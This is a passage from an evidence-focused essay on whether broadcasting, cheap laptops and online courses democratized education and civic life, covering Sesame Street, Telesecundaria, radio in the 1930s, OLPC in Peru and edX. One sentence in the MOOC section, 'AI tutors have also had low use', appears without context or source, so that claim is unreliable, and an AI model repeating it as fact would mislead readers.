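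These findings are compatible because Chu and Schramm's studies measured how well students learned from television, while the surveys measured how much teachers used it when no researcher had arranged it. In a typical comparison, researchers had one class watch a televised lesson and another learn from a teacher, then tested both. A teacher who already explains fractions well gains little from a broadcast that explains them equally well, and has to schedule the class around its timetable.

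At such low levels of use, even excellent television lessons would have made little difference. If television took up 3% of class time and pupils learned 20% more during those minutes, their total learning would rise by only 0.6%.

With equal results, television could still have made schooling cheaper, as forecast, if districts had used it to employ fewer teachers. But most kept a teacher in every classroom and paid for television as an extra.

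Chu and Schramm also found nine studies that compared television with no teaching at all, and pupils taught by television did better in all nine. This is unsurprising, but it suggests that television could help children most when they would otherwise have no lesson. Sesame Street and Telesecundaria both served such children.

### Sesame Street

When Sesame Street first aired in November 1969, most American three- and four-year-olds did not go to preschool. The programme aimed to prepare young children for school, "especially those from economically disadvantaged homes" (Kearney and Levine, 2015, *Can children's television improve school outcomes?*). Its producer, the Children's Television Workshop, began with about $8 million, roughly half from the federal government and much of the rest from the Carnegie and Ford foundations.

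Educators and psychologists first agreed on what Sesame Street should teach, such as recognizing letters and counting. Researchers then showed trial segments to young children while a slide projector next to the television displayed competing pictures. If the children looked away from the television too often, the producers changed or dropped the segment.

Education Week (2015) reports that between 28% and 35% of American children aged two to five watched Sesame Street in 1970, and between 33% and 42% in 1971.

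The Educational Testing Service ran the first evaluations of Sesame Street and found that children who watched more learned more letters and numbers. But parents who have their children watch educational programmes may also read to them more, which would produce the same pattern. In 1975 the psychologist Thomas Cook and colleagues reanalysed the data and pointed out that the evaluators had visited many families and encouraged them to watch. The gains looked smaller among children whose families had not been encouraged. Better-off children also tended to watch more, so Cook's group suspected that the programme might be widening the achievement gap it was meant to close.

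Forty years later the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine found a natural experiment in how Sesame Street was broadcast. Stations in some places carried it on a very high frequency (VHF) channel, which most televisions received well, while stations in others used an ultra-high frequency (UHF) channel, which had a weaker signal and which many older sets could not receive at all. About two-thirds of households with a television could receive the programme in 1969, according to Quartz's *Economists explain why kids who watched Sesame Street did better in school*. In the working paper *Early Childhood Education by MOOC* (2016), Kearney and Levine used channel type and distance from the transmitter to estimate how well each area could receive the programme.

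To account for other differences between the areas, they also looked at older children there, who had started school before Sesame Street existed. If the younger children did better than the older ones by a wider margin where reception was good, the programme was a likely reason. The method would still give a wrong answer if something else began helping young children in those areas at the same time.

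Kearney and Levine had no test scores for these children, so they used the 1980 census to estimate whether pupils were in the usual grade for their age. Education Week reports that ninth graders from areas with strong reception were 3 percentage points more likely to be in the usual grade than those from areas with weak reception. An early version of the study found particularly large effects for boys and black children. Strong reception reduced the risk of falling behind by 16% for boys and by about 14% for black children.

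The result is good evidence that a television programme helped children progress through school. It probably understates the effect on a regular viewer, because it averages together children who watched and neighbours who didn't. Being in the right grade is also a crude measure of learning, since a school may promote a pupil who is struggling. In the version published in 2019, *Early Childhood Education by Television*, Kearney and Levine describe their estimates for adult education and earnings as "generally imprecise," so it is unclear whether the programme had a modest lasting benefit or none.

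The evidence on who benefited most is weaker than the evidence on the average effect. The early result for black children suggests that the programme narrowed a gap, but the summary of the published version singles out only boys. Even so, Levine put the cost at about $5 per child per year in 2015 prices, and very few programmes for young children cost so little.

### Telesecundaria

Unlike Sesame Street, which filled an hour of a young child's day at home, Mexico's Telesecundaria provides three years of school. After a closed-circuit pilot, the government began broadcasting its lessons in 1968 for villages that had no secondary school and could not easily attract specialist teachers.

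A telesecundaria is a school with classrooms, which pupils attend every day. In the classic form, the class watches a short broadcast lesson and then spends the rest of the hour on discussion and exercises from a matching textbook. One teacher takes the class for every subject, whereas a standard secondary school needs a separate teacher for each. Mayo, McAnany and Klees (1975), in *The Mexican Telesecundaria*, described telesecundaria pupils as children who would otherwise have had no access to schooling beyond sixth grade. These schools now serve more than 1.4 million pupils a year, according to Fabregas and Navarro-Sola, in *Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations*.

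The government opened the schools gradually, which gave economists another natural experiment. They could compare areas that received many telesecundarias with areas that received few, and people young enough to attend with people already too old when the schools opened. *Secondary Schools with Televised Lessons* (Navarro-Sola, 2021) found that for every additional telesecundaria per 50 children, ten more children enrolled in lower-secondary education.

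The effects lasted into adult life. Navarro-Sola (2025), in *Broadcasting Education at Scale*, reports that people from areas where the government built many of these schools were 8 percentage points more likely to finish lower-secondary school. On average they had 0.4 more years of education and earned 8% more per hour. These figures include everyone of the right age in the area, whether or not they attended a telesecundaria.

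The size of the return is less certain than its direction. Dividing 8% by 0.4 gives about 20% higher hourly earnings for each extra year of school, while the 2021 paper estimated that each year raised income by 12.5% to 13.9%. Either return would be large, and the figures need not match, because the two papers measure pay differently and the schools may also have helped in ways that years of education don't capture.

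Telesecundaria also has a much stronger claim to have democratized education than the American classroom projects, because most of the benefit went to children who would otherwise have been out of school. But Fabregas and Navarro-Sola found that earnings rose three times as much in places with a varied economy as in farming areas, presumably because those places had more jobs in which a secondary education raised pay.

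Most of this evidence concerns the effect of opening a school where there had been none, and television was only one part of that school, so it doesn't show that pupils learn more from a broadcast than from a specialist in the room. Emilio Borghesan and Gabrielle Vasey made that comparison more directly by following pupils' test scores in telesecundarias and traditional schools. They found that telesecundaria pupils narrowed the gap in Spanish with each year of enrolment. In mathematics, they overtook pupils at traditional schools by eighth grade and were 28 points ahead by ninth.

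Those raw trends could mislead, because families choose schools for reasons that may also affect learning. In *The Marginal Returns to Distance Education* (2024), Borghesan and Vasey used a statistical model to allow for such choices and still found that the average pupil would gain in both subjects from attending a telesecundaria. Similarly, Navarro-Sola found labour-market returns comparable to those from standard schools. These studies at least give no sign that replacing specialists with broadcasts and one general teacher did pupils much harm.

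### What the two successes shared

Sesame Street and Telesecundaria each served a defined audience with a specific need. Sesame Street was for young children who hadn't started school, and Telesecundaria was for teenagers with no secondary school nearby. MPATI, by contrast, offered courses to any school within range, including many whose teachers could already cover the material.

Both also made lessons for that audience and tested them first, Sesame Street with its slide projector and Telesecundaria with its closed-circuit pilot. MPATI reviewed its lessons carefully before broadcasting them but could rarely afford to replace them. Less than 5% of its proposed 1965–66 budget was for developing courses, and one teacher complained of having to use the same Spanish lessons year after year.

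Finally, both had public money for long enough to build an audience. Telesecundaria has been part of Mexico's state school system for more than half a century. Sesame Street had federal grants in its early years and a place on public television stations, although sales of toys and books later paid for much of it. Lasting support matters because television costs so much at the start. MPATI was on the air for seven years, but Jamison and Klees concluded in *The Cost of instructional radio and television for developing countries* that a project has to last 15 to 20 years before its costs fall to a reasonable level.

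Public money alone was not enough. Hagerstown's taxpayers supported television for decades, and local teachers made the lessons for local pupils. But those pupils already had a teacher in the room, so television could add much less than in a Mexican village without a secondary school.

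## Radio, television and the informed voter

Tests of televised lessons could measure whether a broadcast taught arithmetic, but not whether broadcasting made anyone a better citizen. James Harbord, a retired general who was president of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), made one of the clearest forecasts that it would. He published it in April 1929 in The Forum, a magazine of political and social commentary, as a reply to an attack on radio in the previous issue. The National Humanities Center's *The Radio* reprints long extracts from both articles.

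Harbord began with an ancient Greek belief that a democracy could have only a few thousand voters, because a single speaker could reach no more. Radio removed that limit. He thought it also changed how speeches affected people. At a rally, the speaker's gestures and the cheering crowd could carry voters away. At home each listener sat alone, "free from the contagion of the crowd," and "only the logic of the issue" could move him. Harbord's evidence was the 1928 presidential campaign, in which the candidates' broadcasts reached an estimated thirty to forty million people and party committees spent about $2 million on airtime. Those figures don't show how listeners made up their minds. RCA made its money from radio, so Harbord had a commercial interest in the forecast, as Edison had in his.

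Jack Woodford, a pulp fiction writer, recalled that people had once expected radio to broaden American culture and bring peace on earth. Instead, he complained, it had become "just another disintegrating toy" for advertisers to pester them with. He had searched the airwaves for something sensible and found jazz tunes he couldn't tell apart, speeches written by ghost writers and a news item about a man who bit a dog. He expected the loudspeaker to disappear into "blessed oblivion," as the iron deer, an old-fashioned lawn ornament, had.

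Woodford's forecast was wrong. *Radio's Impact on New Deal Spending* (Strömberg, 1999) reports that around 80% of American households had a radio by 1940. In a poll about that year's presidential campaign, 52% of voters named radio as their main source of information and 38% named newspapers. Woodford's complaint that advertisers had taken over the medium was much better founded than his forecast.

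Harbord's only dated prediction was that Americans would see the candidates as well as hear them in the 1932 campaign. It failed because television was still experimental and had hardly any viewers. His main forecast, that radio would inform voters and protect them from appeals to emotion, is harder to judge because it combines two claims. A voter can learn more about politics and still fall for a demagogue, so each claim has to be checked separately.

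### Relief money and radio ownership

The first large studies, in the 1940s, found that radio and newspapers changed few votes. Prat and Strömberg (2011), in *The Political Economy of Mass Media*, explain that media seemed mainly to strengthen people's existing beliefs, because people chose and filtered what they took in. Economists later studied the question with different methods, and some also examined what governments did for listeners.

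Strömberg studied the Federal Emergency Relief program, which distributed $3.6 billion between 1933 and 1935 and at its peak supported about 16% of Americans. The federal government gave the money to the states, and each governor divided it among the counties. Strömberg compared about 3,000 counties to see whether those with more radios received more relief.

In Strömberg's model, a governor who wants to be re-elected sends more relief money to counties where more people hear his promises. A promise of relief gains votes only from people who hear it, turn out to vote, and are undecided enough for the money to change their minds. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 adults, half of whom vote, and a promise wins over one in ten of the voters who hear it. If 60% of adults in the first county hear the promise, the governor gains 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 30 votes there. If only 20% hear it in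 the second county, he gains 10. He won't send everything to the first county, because each further dollar means less to people who have already had help. Instead, he shifts money until the last dollar wins the same number of votes everywhere.

Voters can also learn from radio whom to thank or blame for a decision that a politician has already made. Either way, politicians have more reason to win over voters who know more. If radio also leads more people to vote, politicians have even more reason to win over the county.

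Richer counties had more radios, which complicates the comparison, but they also needed less relief, so wealth should have reduced the relief money going to counties with many radios. Strömberg had no direct figures for county income, so he used stand-ins such as shop wages, crop values, bank deposits and house prices. He also accounted for unemployment, race, age and schooling. Adding the measures of income and wealth strengthened the link between radio and relief.

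In an average county, 26% of households had a radio, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. Strömberg estimated that each additional percentage point of radio ownership raised relief spending by 0.62%, so a county one standard deviation above another received about 11% more, or a little over $2 per person at the average of $20. Most of the effect came from voters who could respond to promises, and only about a tenth came from higher turnout.

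The published article, *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (Strömberg, 2004), reports the same main finding, that counties with many listeners received more relief. The estimate shrank slightly over the years, and the 2011 review that Strömberg wrote with Andrea Prat gives it as 9%. People who care about politics may be quicker to buy a radio and better at demanding relief, which would produce the same pattern even if broadcasts had no effect. According to the review, Strömberg checked for this by using differences in reception caused by ground conductivity and woodland, and the result held. The check is more convincing for conductivity than for woodland, since heavily forested counties may have had distinctive economies.

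Radio shifted influence towards some people who had lacked it. Delivering a daily newspaper to remote farms was expensive, while a broadcast cost the same however far away the listener lived. Strömberg estimated that radio raised the relief going to a rural county by 20% relative to an otherwise identical urban one. But governors had limited budgets, so extra relief for counties with more radios meant less for others. In some counties fewer than 1% of households had a radio, and people there probably lost out. Counties also received about 2% less relief for each additional percentage point of illiteracy.

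The effect on turnout is also encouraging, though its total size is uncertain. Strömberg estimated that one in ten people who got a radio started voting because of it. Between 1920 and 1940, votes rose from 25% to 37% of the population, and he attributed about eight of those twelve percentage points to radio. He reached this total by scaling up differences between counties, which assumes that the last households to buy a radio responded much like the first. The 2011 review estimates that going from no radios to a radio in every home had an effect of seven points.

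These results support the first half of Harbord's forecast. Radio informed voters well enough for governors to notice, and it brought some voters to the polls. But the study can't show that listeners had become more logical, because a voter who rewards a governor for relief money may be acting out of self-interest, loyalty or a liking for his voice.

### One transmitter, two messages

Germany is a better test of the second half, because the political content of its radio changed twice in about four years. *Radio and the Rise of Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2013) studies how these changes affected the Nazi vote.

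From 1926 a regulation banned party politics from German radio, and during the 1928 election listeners heard concerts, plays and lectures. In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organized a referendum against paying reparations for the First World War. The government used radio to campaign for a "no" vote, and political broadcasts continued after that. In the election campaigns of 1930 and 1932, all the major parties except the Nazis and the Communists received airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, took control of radio, and filled it with Nazi propaganda before the election in March.

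Adena and colleagues used the location and power of each transmitter to calculate how strong the signal was in every locality at each election. They then compared places in the same province that had similar populations and had voted similarly in 1924, before radio spread.

| Election | Political content of radio | Nazi vote where the signal was stronger |
|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | None | No different |
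| September 1930 to November 1932 | Favourable to the government, hostile to the Nazis | Lower |
| March 1933 | Nazi propaganda | Rose faster than elsewhere, which cancelled the earlier gap |

A single comparison of places with strong and weak signals could mislead. Places near a transmitter might have had more factories, for example, and factory workers might have been less likely to vote Nazi. But the factories should also have made a difference in 1928, and their effect wouldn't have reversed within a few weeks of Hitler's appointment. Any other explanation has to account for an effect that began in 1929 and reversed in early 1933, both mainly where reception was good. The researchers also looked at places whose reception changed when new transmitters opened between 1930 and 1932, and again found that anti-Nazi radio reduced the Nazi vote.

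The revised version of the study, published in 2015, estimates that radio lowered the Nazis' share of the vote by about four points in 1930, from 22.3% to 18.2%, and raised it by about three points in March 1933, from 41.0% to 43.9%. Those three points are a little over a quarter of the 10.8 points the Nazis had gained since November 1932. The 2013 version compares the actual result with what would have happened if radio had continued but the Nazis had not taken it over, and puts the difference at five points. This is larger because hostile broadcasts would have continued to reduce the Nazi vote.

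Radio was therefore a modest cause of the Nazi victory. By March 1933 the government had also suspended most civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders. Nazi radio propaganda was less persuasive per listener than the anti-Nazi broadcasts of the previous three years. Adena and colleagues suggest that without radio the Nazis might have entered government two and a half years earlier, but this depends on guesses about how other politicians would have bargained with a larger Nazi party.

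Harbord had expected radio to replace the excitement of the crowd, but in Germany radio and rallies reinforced each other. Nazi broadcasts gained more votes in places where Hitler had already spoken at a rally. Later broadcasts also encouraged hatred. Where radio reached more people, more of them wrote anti-Jewish letters to the Nazi newspaper Der Stürmer, and the authorities deported more Jews, which the researchers take as a sign that more neighbours had denounced them. These open expressions of anti-Semitism increased mainly in places where people had attacked Jews during the Black Death, almost six centuries earlier. This fits the old finding that media mostly strengthen existing beliefs, though here the effect was enormously harmful.

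The anti-Nazi broadcasts are an awkward example of radio serving democracy, because the government controlled the news and kept its most dangerous opponents off the air. This helped to hold down the Nazi vote for three years, but when Hitler became head of the government, he inherited a system that could already send one political message to the whole country. A more independent system might have done less to limit his support before 1933, but it would have been harder for him to take over.

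Radio could also strengthen a dictatorship that did not need to win elections. Gehlbach reports in *Radio and Repression in Stalin's Soviet Union* that a one-standard-deviation increase in signal strength was associated with about 40% more arrests in the decades before and during the Great Terror of 1937–38. Where the signal was stronger, a larger share of the people arrested were executed.

### Father Coughlin and black radio

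American radio had no propaganda ministry, but its most popular demagogue, Father Charles Coughlin, was able to buy airtime. Coughlin, a Catholic priest, turned from religious programmes to politics during the Depression and attracted about 30 million listeners a week. He supported Franklin Roosevelt at first, but by 1936 he was calling the president "anti-God" and accusing him of serving both bankers and communists, and he helped found a third party to run against him. The commercial stations that sold him time had little room for university lectures in the 1930s.

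*Media, pulpit, and populist persuasion* (Wang, 2021) found that exposure to Coughlin's broadcasts reduced Roosevelt's share of the vote in 1936. Wang used the location, frequency and power of Coughlin's stations, and the effect of hills and valleys on their signals, to compare similar counties that happened to receive the programme more or less clearly. In the dissertation from which the article came, *Technology, Media, and Political Change*, Wang (2020) estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered Roosevelt's share by about two percentage points. Coughlin had backed Roosevelt in 1932, so Wang also compared the two elections and found that Roosevelt lost support between them where people could hear Coughlin well.

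In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang estimated that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt. Such rates normally exclude people who would have voted that way anyway. Most studies of news media find rates between 6% and 20%, so Coughlin was unusually persuasive, though Roosevelt still won all but two states.

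Coughlin's listeners were at home, as Harbord had described, and many probably heard him alone or with their families, but this did not protect them from his influence. The writer Wallace Stegner, who admired Coughlin's delivery, described its "confidential intimacy," which suggests that a voice in the living room could have its own emotional pull. Later in the decade Coughlin's programmes became openly anti-Semitic, and cities with more exposure to them were more likely to form a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization. Education seems to have helped people resist, since Coughlin had less influence in counties where more people could read.

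The broadcasters' national association acted in 1939 to end Coughlin's programmes, after the Catholic Church had distanced itself from him. Private broadcasters had given him his audience before they took him off the air, but Wang found that his effect on voting persisted afterwards.

The same dissertation includes a much more hopeful case. By 1960 some stations in the South were broadcasting for black listeners, in states where officials had long used literacy tests and intimidation to keep black citizens from voting. Wang again used the terrain to compare places with better and worse reception. Where people could hear these stations more clearly, more black citizens registered to vote, and chapters of the civil rights organization NAACP were more common. These areas also received more state aid, and their representatives in Congress gave more support to civil rights bills.

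Of radio's effects on politics, this is the closest to democratizing in the strict sense, because it gave influence to people whom the law and local officials had shut out. It also resembles Strömberg's account of the 1930s, in which politicians give more to voters who are informed and likely to turn out. But the stations reached people during a mass movement for civil rights, and they might have achieved much less without local organizers for listeners to join.

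### Television and falling turnout

Harbord had promised sight as well as sound, and later forecasters hoped that pictures would help voters judge character. In November 1959 Senator John F. Kennedy wrote in TV Guide that viewers' impressions of a candidate's honesty, intelligence and other qualities were likely to be "uncannily correct." Van Zile had similarly trusted film audiences to judge what they saw. Kennedy also warned that people with money and skill in public relations could manipulate television.

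In May 1961, eighteen months after Kennedy's article, his new FCC chairman, Newton Minow, gave the National Association of Broadcasters a much less flattering account of television. Minow said that nothing was better than television when it was good, but he invited the broadcasters to watch their own stations for a whole day and said they would see a "vast wasteland." He counted 59 hours of adventure, situation comedy, variety, quizzes and films in the 73½ hours of prime evening time the networks planned for the next season. He also reminded the station owners that they were using public airwaves and that their licences were not permanent.

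A schedule full of comedies does not prove that television harmed civic life, because viewers might also have watched the news, and might have ignored politics just as much without a television. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, measured the effect using differences in when television reached different parts of the United States. Some cities had a station in the 1940s, but others had to wait well into the 1950s, partly because the FCC stopped issuing new licences between 1948 and 1952 while it revised its channel plans.

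If television reduced voting, turnout should have started to fall earlier in the places that received television earlier. Comparing changes in turnout between early and late places removes the effects of lasting differences, such as one city always voting more than its neighbours, and of national events that affected everyone at once, such as an exciting presidential race. The comparison could still be wrong if turnout in the early television cities was going to fall anyway for some other reason.

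Gentzkow found that television reduced voter turnout, and he attributed between a quarter and a half of the total decline since the 1950s to it. Prat and Strömberg report that its introduction reduced turnout in congressional races by two percent. Other changes in this period would be expected to raise turnout, since Americans were becoming richer and better educated and states were removing legal barriers to registration.

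The likely mechanism is that television replaced media that covered politics more. When it arrived, people read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio, and surveys showed that they knew less about politics. Gentzkow found the largest effects in congressional elections held without a presidential race, which newspapers covered extensively and television barely covered, if at all. Someone who watched television for an hour instead of reading the newspaper might have learned as much as before about the president, but would have heard much less about the local candidates for Congress.

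Later evidence supports this explanation. Prat and Strömberg describe a study that compared places where newspapers had more or less reason to cover the local member of the House of Representatives, depending on how closely a paper's sales area matched the district. About 31% of voters could name a House candidate, and the estimates suggest that only 15% could have done so without newspaper coverage. Voters learned little about their representatives from radio or television. Wang found a similar pattern with the telegraph. When it brought faster news from Washington to American newspapers in the 1840s, turnout rose in presidential elections but not in House elections, which Washington news covered less.

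Television could raise turnout when it carried political news that viewers would otherwise have missed. According to Prat and Strömberg, the arrival of local Spanish-language television raised turnout among Hispanic Americans in a metropolitan area by 5 to 10 percentage points. Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel, who made that estimate, concluded that the decline Gentzkow had found came from watching programmes with little political information, not from television as such. In Sweden, people who began watching a new commercial channel increased their political knowledge and participation more than others did. This is weaker evidence because they had chosen to watch the channel, but it still makes television in general harder to blame for the decline in turnout.

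The same medium could therefore help or harm civic life, depending on its content. German governments chose content to gain or hold power, while American stations chose it to attract an audience that advertisers would pay to reach. Oberholzer-Gee and Waldfogel found that even the Spanish-language news that brought more people to the polls was less likely to be available where the Hispanic population was smaller, however much people there might have learned from it.

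## Cheap laptops and free online courses

In 2005 Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started a nonprofit organization, One Laptop per Child (OLPC), to build a rugged laptop called the XO for $100. He wanted poor children to have a machine that they controlled themselves, unlike radio and television, where broadcasters chose the content. He planned for governments to buy the laptops in bulk and give them away, as some already did with textbooks and shoes. According to MIT News, half of the world's 1.2 billion schoolchildren lived in remote rural areas. Negroponte argued that building schools and training teachers would not be enough to reach them, and that the children would have to do much of the teaching themselves.

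### A laptop for $100

In a Carnegie Council lecture in autumn 2005, Negroponte explained how the price could fall so far. About half the price of an ordinary laptop went to sales, marketing, distribution and profit, and he said a nonprofit selling to governments would have none of these costs. Huge orders would lower the remaining costs. One company had refused to make him a cheap projector chip, then wavered when he mentioned that he needed 150 million a year.

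*One laptop per child* (Kraemer, Dedrick and Sharma, 2009) reports that he had first presented the idea that January at the World Economic Forum, where he estimated that OLPC could ship up to 150 million laptops a year by the end of 2007. At a software conference in 2006, according to Computerwoche, he gave a much lower figure for the first year but was impatient with the World Bank's questions about studies, saying, "There is no time for pilots." That July, Education Week (2006) reported a target of up to 150 million laptops by 2008, and in October he said at MIT that the price would fall each year.

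| | Laptops | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast, January 2005 | Up to 150 million a year by the end of 2007 | $100 |
| Forecast, autumn 2005 | Up to 200 million in the second year | Perhaps $115 at first, then falling |
| Forecasts, 2006 | 7 to 10 million in 2007, 100 million in 2008 | $138 in 2007, $100 by 2008, $50 by 2010 |
| Result | 370,500 made by the third quarter of 2008 | $199 in 2009 |

OLPC eventually produced just under 3 million laptops, according to *What Happened to the ‘$100 Laptop’?* (Young, 2019), an interview with Morgan Ames, who wrote a book about the project. That is 2% of what Negroponte had forecast for a single year.

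Price and volume depended on each other, as they had for the lessons broadcast from an aeroplane over the American Midwest. OLPC needed enormous orders to reach $100, and some governments lost interest when the price stayed near $200. Nigeria dropped a former president's pledge to buy a million laptops, partly because of the price. Libya, which had planned to buy up to 1.2 million, chose a rival machine from Intel. The Intel machine cost more, but it ran Windows, and Intel offered free laptops and teacher training with it. OLPC at first accepted only orders of a million or more, but it lowered the minimum to 250,000 in April 2007 and later dropped it.

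Negroponte had also overestimated what poor countries could afford. He said that even the poorest country spent about $200 a year on each child's education, so a $100 laptop that lasted five years would take up only a tenth of the budget. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) cites a much lower average of $48 per primary pupil in low-income countries. A $200 laptop that lasted as long would cost $40 of that each year, not counting repairs or training.

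In *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (Jenkins, 2019), Ames said that Uruguay and Peru bought about a million laptops each. Rwanda, the only African country with a large project, bought about 250,000. When the laptop was first shown publicly in 2005, African delegates objected that it would harm the environment and extend rich countries' power over Africa. Many African governments also could not afford it, while most Latin American countries had middle incomes and could. So a project for the world's poorest children mainly reached children in countries that were not among the poorest, although Peru sent many of its laptops to its poorest districts.

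OLPC may have increased access more by alarming its competitors than by supplying its own laptops. After Negroponte's announcement, Intel designed a small laptop for schools, Microsoft offered poor countries Windows and Office together for $3 a copy, and the Taiwanese company Asus sold more than 300,000 of its new cheap notebooks. Kraemer and colleagues thought OLPC's apparent failure might lead to wider success. But they also doubted that companies could make a profit from the poorest children, whom Negroponte had most wanted to help.

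### Peru's lottery

The best evidence on whether children learned more comes from rural Peru. In 2009 researchers used a lottery to decide which small schools in the country's poorest districts would receive an XO for every pupil and teacher. After about 15 months, Cristia and colleagues compared 209 schools in the programme with 110 that were not. (The journal version, *Technology and child development* (2017), counts 318 schools instead of 319.)

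Access rose to 1.18 computers per pupil in the laptop schools, compared with 0.12 in the others, and use rose too. In the laptop schools, 82% of pupils had used a computer at school in the previous week, compared with 26% elsewhere, and 42% had used one at home, compared with 4%.

But the pupils learned no more mathematics or language. The estimated effect on their average score was 0.003 standard deviations (SD), with a standard error of 0.055. The true effect usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate, so the trial could have missed a gain of about 0.1 SD. It could not have missed a gain as large as that from Nicaragua's radio mathematics lessons, which was more than a full SD.

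Pupils were supposed to take the laptops home, but only about 40% did in the week before the survey. Some head teachers kept the machines at school to protect them, and some parents feared they would have to pay for damage. Negroponte had met the same problem in Cambodia several years earlier. Parents there had forbidden their children to open the laptops, until his son told the children that they couldn't break the machines.

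How pupils used the laptops probably mattered more. The laptops did not change how much pupils read, even though each one contained about 200 e-books and only 26% of pupils in the comparison schools had more than five books at home. Computer logs showed that pupils spent much of their time on word processing, the calculator, games, music and recording. The laptops had no software tied directly to the mathematics and language lessons, and teachers had no clear guidance on which activities to use for each part of the curriculum.

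Negroponte wanted children to "learn learning," an idea he took from the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert, who had children program computers so that they would think about how they learned. An admirer could therefore argue that he never meant the XO to prepare pupils for exams. The first trial gave this view a little support. Pupils in the laptop schools scored 0.11 SD higher on tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and mental speed, a gain equal to about five months of normal development. If the laptops had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. In 2013, four years after the laptops arrived, researchers gave similar tests in other schools from the same lottery and found no gain.

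Those schools were part of a much longer study, *Laptops in the Long Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2025), which followed 531 schools that had taken part in the lottery but not in the first trial. The study could not continue with the original schools because the government had given laptops to the comparison group once that trial ended. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the study, reports that second graders' results in national exams from 2009 to 2016 did not improve, and rules out a gain of more than 0.05 SD. Pupils from the laptop schools were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enrol in university. The share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by 1 percentage point.

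Some laptops reached the comparison schools from 2011 onwards, so the difference in laptop access between the groups shrank. This could have hidden a small benefit, but Cueto and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at the early years, when the difference was largest.

The children did learn to use the XO. By 2013 their skills with it were 0.40 SD higher, according to an earlier version of the study (2024). But they were only slightly better with ordinary computers and no better with the internet. Their teachers were 35 percentage points more likely to have had training, but they were no more skilled with computers than other teachers and used computers only a little more in class.

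Hardly any of the schools in the first trial had internet access, so the trial doesn't show whether connected laptops would have done better. Cueto and colleagues cite a study of Peruvian schools that gained internet access, in which test scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 SD after one year and by 0.06 to 0.11 SD after five. Access was not assigned at random, so this estimate is less reliable. Other researchers gave children in Lima laptops with internet access to use at home and found no short-term gain. In Uruguay, an early comparison of 27 schools found higher scores in mathematics and language, but a later study found no effect on finishing high school or entering university.

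The children did not entirely control the XO either. Ames, who spent seven months with the project in Paraguay, told Young that companies soon began making content for it. Nestlé commissioned branded games, and the children's channel Nickelodeon ran a competition full of advertising.

By 2012 Negroponte was testing whether children could teach themselves without a school. OLPC left sealed boxes of tablets in two Ethiopian villages, each with about 20 first-grade-age children who had never seen printed words. He said that within two weeks they were singing alphabet songs, and that within five months they had "hacked Android," the tablets' operating system. OLPC's technology chief explained that they had got around software that locked the desktop settings. One boy wrote the word "Lion" in a paint program. This was impressive for children without a teacher, but it is far from reading. Negroponte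 said that a proper answer would take up to two more years and a fresh start in a new village, according to MIT Technology Review's *Given Tablets but No Teachers, Ethiopian Children Teach Themselves*.

### Ten universities and a billion students

While OLPC was trying to supply laptops, several American professors set out to offer courses to people who already had a computer and an internet connection. In 2011 Sebastian Thrun, a computer scientist at Stanford, helped put a course on artificial intelligence online for free, and roughly 160,000 people signed up. The press soon called such courses massive open online courses, or MOOCs. Thrun co-founded a company, Udacity, to offer more of them, and two other Stanford computer scientists, Daphne Koller and Andrew Ng, founded Coursera. Harvard and MIT committed $60 million to edX, a nonprofit platform, according to its president, Anant Agarwal,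 in an interview with Mitra (2013).

Thrun made the most extreme forecast, saying in 2012 that in 50 years there would be "only 10 institutions in the world delivering higher education" (quoted by Downes in *on a world with only 10 universities*). According to eCampus News (2014), he told a reporter that Udacity could be one of them. The deadline is 2062, so the forecast has not yet failed, but there has been no sign of such a collapse in the number of institutions. The forecast also leaves open who would have access, since ten universities could teach everyone or only those who could pay. Udacity's stated aim was closer to democratizing education. *Sebastian Thrun on the Future of Learning* (MIT Technology Review, 2013) described it as making education affordable for everyone, with free classes and college credit in some of them for $150.

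Koller was more careful. In a June 2012 TED talk, *What we're learning from online education*, she asked what would happen if anyone in the world could have the best education. Coursera (2012) suggested the next day that the next Albert Einstein might be "living in a remote village in Africa." Koller set no date and did not say how many such people would come forward, so a single brilliant student could count as a success. EdX soon found one in Battushig Myanganbayar, a 15-year-old in Mongolia who earned a perfect score in its first course, on electronic circuits, and went on to study at MIT. But he also had help in person. The New York Times Magazine reported in 2013 that his headmaster, an MIT graduate, had brought in a doctoral student from Stanford to run laboratory classes alongside the videos.

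Agarwal's forecast had a number but no deadline, and its wording changed. "Our vision is to educate a billion people," he said in June 2012 (Sen 2012, *We Are Democratising Education*). In February 2013 he told Mitra that he wanted to teach engineering to a billion. That October the Harvard Graduate School of Education described his personal goal as eventually "reaching" a billion students, which requires much less than educating them. EdX had reached 1.4 million by then. Early in 2019 Agarwal counted 20 million learners on edX and another 20 million on other sites that used its software, together 4% of a billion.

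### Who signed up

Harvard and MIT let researchers study the records of their edX courses, so these courses are much easier to assess than those of private companies. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) analysed every course the two universities ran on edX from 2012 to May 2018. The courses drew 12.67 million registrations from 5.63 million people.

On average, 52% of the people who registered for a course never opened its material. AI tutors have also had low use. The share of new learners who registered for another Harvard or MIT course the next year fell from 38% for those who started in 2012–13 to 10% for those who started in 2016–17. (The article's text gives 7%, but its supplementary table shows 53,030 returning out of 531,213.) Hill (2019), in *MOOCs in Decline*, pointed out that the platforms made up for such losses by adding more universities.

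Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente also concluded that growth was "concentrated almost entirely in the world's most affluent countries," though their own figures show less concentration than that. They sorted countries by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, health and education. Between 2012–13 and the peak in 2015–16, about 62% of the growth in enrolments came from the most developed group of countries, 19% from the medium group, which included India, and only 1.5% from the least developed.

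The certificates show a clearer pattern. This table gives enrolments in the first and last years of the data, and certificates earned per 100 enrolments.

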